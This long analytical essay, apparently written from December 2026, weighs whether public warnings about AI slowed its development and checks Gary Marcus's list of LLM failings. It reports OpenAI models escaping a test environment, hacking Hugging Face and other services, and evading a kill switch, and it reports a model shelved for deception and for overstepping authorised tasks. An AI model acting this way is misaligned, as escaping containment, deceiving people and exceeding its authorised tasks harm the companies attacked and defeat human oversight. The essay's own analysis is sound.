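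The rest of the year was similar. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, though growth had slowed sharply since the spring. On 18 November, just before the listing and after months of loud warnings, the company was hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). That is also about 21 times its annual revenue, whereas the terms it had set eight days earlier valued it at only 15 times.

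### What investors gave as reasons

Anthropic (2026) attributed the May round to the growing number of businesses that used Claude in their core operations. The sales figures support this explanation, although companies choose flattering reasons for their press releases. Anthropic said the money would pay for safety research and more computing power to meet demand.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that by November investors were worrying about heavy spending, debt and whether AI companies could turn growth into profit. They also worried about regulation, particularly after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. Marcus considers only one effect of AI warnings on investors, which is to suggest that the product is powerful. Warnings also make it more likely that a government will restrict the product.

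GPT-2 is a useful comparison because OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2019, so sales can't explain why anyone invested. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July, five months after OpenAI said it was holding GPT-2 back. The timing fits Marcus's argument better than that of any other AI investment, but Kevin Scott of Microsoft testified that the company was worried about Google. GPT-2's abilities may well have impressed him, but his testimony gives no reason to think that OpenAI's fears about the model did.

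Aschenbrenner's fund is the clearest example of investors putting in money because of a forecast of AGI, and it mostly bought shares from other shareholders. No comparable evidence connects a warning with any of the large rounds Anthropic or OpenAI raised after ChatGPT. If a memo turned up in which an investor gave the Mythos announcement as a reason for investing, it would still be unclear why the investor needed the announcement when Anthropic's revenue had tripled in about three months.

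Raising money also doesn't necessarily speed up AI. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it. Revenue from customers was covering most of its costs. The unspent money helps persuade suppliers that Anthropic can honour its commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power over the coming years. But most of the money invested in 2026 can have had little effect on AI so far, whatever the investors' reasons.

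### Officials who began to worry

The Mythos warning had a more visible effect in Washington, and that effect went against Marcus's account. Trump's officials had spent a year mocking fears about AI. When the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long.

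By early May 2026 the White House was discussing an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives. The group might recommend that the government formally review new models before release. Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, called this the revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked, and attributed the change to Mythos. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let Lutnick's renamed centre examine their models early. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 120 companies instead of 50, partly because it thought wider access would endanger national security.

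So a warning about a powerful model led an administration committed to fast AI development to ask a company to slow down. Aschenbrenner had predicted in 2024 that officials would respond to a frightening demonstration rather than to essays, and he seems to have been right. Vance had read "AI 2027" a year earlier without changing policy. With Mythos, officials could watch a model find flaws in software that their own departments used.

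The same demonstration made officials want the model. The National Security Agency used it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Some officials worked on getting Mythos to more government agencies while others were still removing Anthropic's models from agencies under the ban that followed the Pentagon dispute. This supports Marcus's point that governments come to covet what frightens them, although officials wanted a tool that worked and didn't need to believe in AGI to see its value. Anthropic had encouraged them in its April announcement, where it combined its warning with race framing by writing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

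Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after what it described as several weeks of work with the government and others, and general sale followed that month. The warning and the government's response to it therefore delayed access for most customers by about two months. They delayed research much less, because Anthropic's own staff had the model throughout.

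## The warnings and slowdowns of autumn 2026

The Mythos warning mostly made customers wait. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their own training, which could delay AGI. In September, a departing researcher's warning drew more than 100 million views. These events are the best evidence so far that warnings can slow AI, but several of the slowdowns came before the researcher's warning, and the one driven most by worry may have delayed dangerous AI by only a few days.

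### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and explained why in a long thread on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives spoke more mildly to the press than in private.

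Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful. He wanted a coordinated slowdown and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

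He didn't reveal any specific wrongdoing. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that anyone under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. A reporter for Fortune (2026) wanted more information and "receipts". The thread is therefore good evidence of what people inside the companies fear, but much weaker evidence that those fears are justified.

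Coxon insisted that he wasn't advertising. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, and by Marcus's reasoning the thread could have raised its value whatever Coxon intended.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Because both still worked there, their comments made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

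### Why this thread spread

Other researchers had resigned over safety with much less effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Their complaints were similar to Coxon's, so the argument alone can't explain the difference.

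Support from Anthropic's current staff helped. Lichtenberg also points to public anger about data centres, which turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe it was dangerous.

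Luck may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. This can happen to true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether AI will kill everyone.

The summer's news probably also made a large difference. When Leike resigned, nobody had heard of an AI model breaking into a company on its own initiative. By the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases.

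Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, though signing one would be much harder than calling for it. These politicians had heard that AI might kill everyone and talked about restricting it, whereas the officials Marcus described in March had heard that it was enormously powerful and wanted it for themselves.

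### What the companies slowed down

The first slowdowns came after two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test in July, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI said the models had seen Hugging Face as a source of material they needed to complete the test. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

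| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of a model called Astra | Tests showing unusual hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face hack and the Astra tests |
| 8 September | Coxon posts his thread | |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
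| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

Coxon's thread can't have caused the August pause, which OpenAI announced three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face hack and early test results suggesting that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The hack is the best explanation for the pause, because it had exposed weaknesses in the environments where OpenAI trained and tested its models. The test results better explain the earlier decision about Astra, because that model had no part in the hack.

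The August pause was also limited. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. But on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and by 9 September it had released Astra.

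In September, OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome a slowdown. Astra's users were using so much computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff that same week that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing, since it can use its chips to serve customers instead. A joint pause would also stop competitors from catching up. But the shortage came after Astra's release, so it doesn't explain the August pause.

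The pause that began on 20 September has an even clearer cause. That day an internal research model got onto the internet through a gap in the filtering meant to block it. OpenAI's kill switch then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Coxon's thread, posted twelve days earlier, may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to carry on as normal, but the model would have escaped and the switch would have failed without it. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds.

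OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because of test results. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. Shelving it was also in OpenAI's interest, because few businesses want to give their email and bank accounts to an agent that deceives them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model.

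### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision is harder to explain. Amodei said the company had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him denying that any incident had prompted the delay.

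Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face hack. He thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He didn't give Coxon's thread as a reason. The essay contained a three-part plan and a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so he had probably started writing it before the thread appeared.

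An earlier warning probably influenced Amodei more. In July, after the hack, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Amodei borrowed its title and linked to it. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Two days before Coxon's thread, Pachocki said he favoured voluntary steps to slow down, along with binding rules.

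Self-interest is only part of the explanation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without losing customers. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that cared only about its image could have given up less.

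A warning could plausibly slow a company that wants to keep going by influencing its employees, though nobody has shown that this happened in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals often became interested in the practice once they heard this. Coxon had urged researchers to consider demanding different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. If enough of them listened, a company that raced ahead would lose some of its best staff.

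The most likely explanation for the delay is that Anthropic's leaders saw AI speeding up their own research and had feared for years where that might lead. Their fear came partly from the movement that Marcus criticises. So did OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, though less directly, which the company had set before any model came near it. A company whose staff had never worried about catastrophe might have repaired its security after the July hack and resumed training the next day.

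Such worries don't reliably lead to pauses, though. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It postponed a training run only after a summer of hacks.

### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

In July, researchers at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. They were likely to welcome Anthropic's delay, but they calculated that it would achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

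The main reason is that Anthropic postponed only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, using a great deal of computing power. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers could still post-train existing models, run smaller experiments and look for better algorithms, with Claude's help. When the big pretraining run started in January, it would benefit from what they had learned.

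By a rough calculation, they could recover some of the lost time through better algorithms. If algorithmic progress triples the usefulness of computing power every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, six weeks of research would make computing power about 13% more useful. A run that would have taken 100 days in November could then reach the same level in about 88 days, and would finish 30 days late instead of 42. If AI did so much of the research that algorithms improved tenfold in a year, the run would take about 77 days and finish 19 days late.

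Neither result is close to three days, so most of the difference must come from progress that doesn't need the new model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a researcher could help build more capable models. If this is right, postponing a pretraining run barely affects when dangerous AI arrives. If post-training is close to its limits, Anthropic needs the new model, and the true delay could be several weeks.

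The result also depends on what Anthropic's researchers do in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that limits its training but keeps discovering better methods can use them later to catch up quickly. One reader of Amodei's essay noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to working on alignment and safety. This shift would lead to fewer such discoveries, so the delay would last longer.

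If OpenAI or Google would have built the first dangerous model anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't postpone that model. Six weeks could therefore be a large sacrifice for Anthropic, as Amodei says, and still gain the world very little time, as Lifland says.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and keeps the best one out of research each time.

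Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait, the minimum that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider, would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with an AI model that was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

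The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Anthropic's security staff also gained six more weeks to work on protecting the next model from thieves before it existed. That work is useful even if a dangerous model arrives on almost the same date. But if the question is only whether warnings slow AI, a delay of two or three days is tiny.

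### The state laws

Campaigners' influence on legislation was easier to trace. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier, co-sponsored a California bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, and would have barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

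State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. The new bill relied mainly on disclosure. Encode, a group that began as a student campaign, co-sponsored both bills, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.

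New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. In June 2025 legislators passed a version that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final text modelled on California's law. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that, from 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

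Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI or makes them ask permission before training a model. SB 53 does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised to pause under certain conditions would have to pause if those conditions were met. But the company can change its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

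The laws could still slow AI indirectly if an audit or an incident report alarmed the public or persuaded legislators to do more, but that might take years. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants campaigners to seek a new California law or executive order that would sharply slow or pause development within six to twelve months. He thinks that without such measures superintelligence could arrive in early 2028, the year of Illinois's first audits.

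The warnings helped produce laws, but the provisions most likely to delay a dangerous model were dropped. Complying with the laws probably costs the companies too little to measurably affect when AGI arrives.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mainly on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Jobs and children had also been the most effective subjects in the earlier test of messages about regulation.

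In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well. Strong federal legislation had become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it. If Congress passes a law that limits training, the people who warned about AI can reasonably claim some of the credit.

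Local opposition to data centres may already have slowed AI more than any law. According to a count reported by Lichtenberg, it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction. Developers can build some of the affected projects elsewhere, so not all of that computing power is lost. The opposition grew before Coxon's thread, and opponents mostly talk about power bills.

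### What Marcus wanted that autumn

Marcus himself spent the autumn warning about AI. In September he complained that talk of extinction had enriched the AI companies. He also discussed Coxon's thread alongside a leading mathematician's fear that AI was discouraging researchers from sharing their work. He argued that most people in the industry who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, a point Talking Points Memo endorsed.

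On 5 October Marcus told Fox Business that AI would lead to loss of life. He called for more regulation and said that neither industry self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). That autumn the White House had backed an accord encouraging companies to let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic had already agreed to do.

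This put Marcus close to Coxon on policy. Both thought the companies were reckless and that outsiders had to restrain them, although Marcus worried about the technology's present failings and Coxon about what it would soon be able to do. The hacks gave both of them evidence, because a model that breaks into a company nobody asked it to attack is unreliable, as Marcus has long said of LLMs, and also capable enough to do serious damage.

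## Was AGI far off? Marcus's list checked in December 2026

Marcus dismissed forecasts of AGI within two or three years because of what LLMs couldn't do. He drafted a list of their failings in the summer of 2025 and reprinted it in March 2026. He wrote that expecting developers to solve all of them in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief".

Those months end between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028, so it is too early to say who was right. Marcus also set a strict standard, requiring every problem to be "fully solved" and the solutions to be in everyday use. People misremember facts and misjudge what they know, so an AI that did most intellectual work as well as people could still have several of the failings on his list. But the list also contains claims about what LLMs could do, which we can check against the evidence of late 2026.

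| Failing on Marcus's list | Verdict, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following basic instructions | Partly overtaken | Models manage very strict formal tasks but still stray from what people asked |
| Hallucination | Standing | Some leading models guess at least half the time when they don't know |
| Reasoning and planning | Overtaken | Proofs of famous open problems; long attacks on networks |
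| Unfamiliar problems | Partly overtaken | New mathematics and new security research, but weak learning on the job |
| Models of the world | Partly overtaken | Good at finding their way around computer networks, behind people at physical tasks |
| Judging their own beliefs | Partly overtaken | At least one model seldom guesses |
| Doing science | Partly overtaken | Superb at proofs, with little sign of asking important new questions |
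| Acting without human help | Overtaken | Models break into a hardened network alone |

### From ten test problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The list was easier to defend when Marcus reprinted it. In February 2026, experts gave AI ten math problems to solve in a week. The results were mixed, and Howlett (2026) concluded from them in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

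In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an 1884 claim about polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes a mathematician who thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the equations of fluid motion, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) says the solution took 88 hours.

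The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the number of primes follows a simple formula, was on the same list of seven. Scientific American reported in August that neither humans nor AI had made progress on it (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files, including a check that used an independently written checker, and found no errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to checks by several other people.

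Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement. But he argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that it didn't mean AGI had arrived, because an exceptional mathematician had guided Claude throughout. He also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had so far taught mathematicians nothing general.

The complaint about length lasted three days, until a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a shorter version on 25 November. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. The complaint about understanding remains. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

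Alpöge's own account partly supports Marcus's claim that the proof needed a human. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the full problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude carried the argument through a branch of mathematics in which Alpöge says he has little mastery, so he couldn't have written much of the proof himself. He works for Anthropic and has a reason to praise Claude, but he was also giving away credit for solving the problem he had dreamed of since childhood.

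OpenAI's models had needed less help the month before. On 6 October the company released solutions or progress on 372 problems, and Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that nobody outside the company knew the procedure or the failure rate. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) provides some of this information. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is low, but mathematicians had failed to solve many of these problems for decades.

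All this makes the item on reasoning and planning out of date. Lean doesn't come up with the steps, though Marcus can still say that it does part of the work, because it rejects any false step before a human sees it.

### How far mathematics generalises

Marcus's main reply is that mathematics is a special case. Lean can instantly check a model's proof, and hundreds of people or more have spent years building a library of mathematics for it. Nobody has an equivalent for medicine or business. Marcus had predicted in 2024, before these proofs, that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

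Marcus compared the Riemann proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he called brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". In September, Scientific American had quoted the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster calling the fluid result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", by which he meant that it should change how mathematicians think. Buckmaster also suggested that the origins of that proof were murkier than they seemed. The comparison supports Buckmaster's point better than Marcus's, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes commercial software and finds flaws in operating systems.

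Marcus's test for taking the danger seriously was whether AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists. In 2025 he saw no evidence that it could, except in menial work such as "autocomplete for coding". That view was no longer tenable by November 2026, because AI was proving theorems, which is not menial work, faster than the people who had spent their careers on the same problems.

Solving a famous problem was still only part of science. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that they solved that problem without this ability and might do the same in AI research, where a company mostly wants to know which method trains a better model and can run an experiment to find out. This is a good answer for AI research, but it doesn't help with a science in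 which each experiment takes a year or nobody agrees on what counts as success.

Marcus also quotes a commentator who pointed out that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas, as happened with earlier mathematics. A result can show that a model can reason even if businesses have no use for it.

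### Breaking into a network alone

Marcus wrote in 2025 that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which LLMs truly acted without human intervention. Hacking is a counterexample. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed.

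In April, Claude Mythos Preview had beaten only a small, weakly defended network. The December network was hardened, and the institute hadn't deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra typically did it for $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

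Models had also acted alone outside tests, most notably when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Marcus takes AI-assisted hacking seriously. In October, during the wave of attacks that some people named "Black October", he agreed with the head of Salesforce, who had called the situation a "code red". In April, Marcus had called the announcement about Mythos overblown.

The same results count against two other items on Marcus's list. A model that invents an attack on an unfamiliar network is coping with something new. It also has to keep track of which machines it controls and what it has already tried, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs have no stable picture of their surroundings. Marcus could reply that good performance doesn't reveal what goes on inside the model.

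*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) makes that argument about AI generally. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. The argument is sound when applied to whether LLMs think as people do, but it matters much less to whether they can do people's work or break into computers.

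AI is weaker at physical tasks. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which implies that it couldn't reliably do so in 2026. Models also learn poorly from experience. Patel now expects superintelligence soon, but still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that anyone who thinks GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work is totally wrong. After six months in a job, an office worker knows which requests to question and whom to ask. A model that needs a fresh explanation each time will struggle with such a job, even if it is good at proving theorems.

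### Guessing, and doing as it's told

Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, is the item on Marcus's list that has held up best. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which the firm published in November, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

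These rates apply only to the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not to all its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, the model with the 4% rate gives 16 wrong answers. The model with the 59% rate gives 236, so a lawyer using it would have to check every answer.

Hallucination and judging one's own beliefs get different verdicts because of this range. Marcus wrote that LLMs lacked "any serious ability" to judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate suggests that an LLM can have this ability, although a model could also get a low rate by refusing too many questions. But developers haven't solved hallucination, because when a model that breaks into hardened networks doesn't know an answer, it still guesses more often than it says it doesn't know.

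Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why this matters outside trivia. People and LLMs judged the reliability of the same news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. The experiment dates from 2025, so it tested older models.

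Marcus's examples of failure at basic instructions were telling the time, counting letters, comparing decimals and keeping to the rules of chess. They were fair examples of how odd LLMs could be, but they have little to do with the problem in late 2026, which is that models that can do a task may still do something else. Models can now produce proofs that a single illegal step would ruin. On 13 November Marcus still called the systems "poor at following instructions", and OpenAI had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had trouble staying within the tasks people authorised. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, disappointed some users too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly went on using Claude.

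Two further items on the list prove little either way. Marcus pointed out that specialised programs beat LLMs at chess and navigation, but they also beat people, so losing to one doesn't show that a mind isn't general. He had a stronger point about the "last mile", the long effort to make a system work reliably in every condition, which self-driving cars had not finished when he wrote.

### Which AGI?

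Whether the forecasters were wrong also depends on how AGI is defined. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of tasks and environments, including new ones. They cite a 2007 definition by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder. They object to redefining AGI in terms of economic output, as OpenAI has. Models that present guesses as fact and don't learn on the job fall short of the older standard, and probably of OpenAI's as well.

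The same essay dismisses AI's early proofs of open problems partly because some such problems had stayed unsolved due to their obscurity. That reason does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) complains about sceptics who respond to each result by naming a later one that would really change their minds. Aaronson says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment, hacked websites together and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. All of these had happened by mid-September 2026.

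The criticism is only partly fair to Marcus. His standard for AGI has always been generality. But in 2025 his test for the danger was whether AI could outcompete human scientists, and by his reply of November 2026 he had added that it must do so without guidance and outside mathematics. In October he allowed that OpenAI's new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or might have no generality at all.

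### What forecasters expect now

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

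If the estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old speed. By then, it had already made roughly the progress on such tasks that someone in the summer of 2025 would have expected by the summer of 2027, when Marcus's 24 months run out. This is one reason a forecast that looked wild in 2025 could look reasonable eighteen months later.

But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which Marcus already expected AI to do well. When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Outsiders also can't fully check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR's other November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that the models Anthropic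 had in July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Patel cites METR's estimate as one reason for changing his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He also cited Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, and leading work doesn't necessarily mean doing it well.

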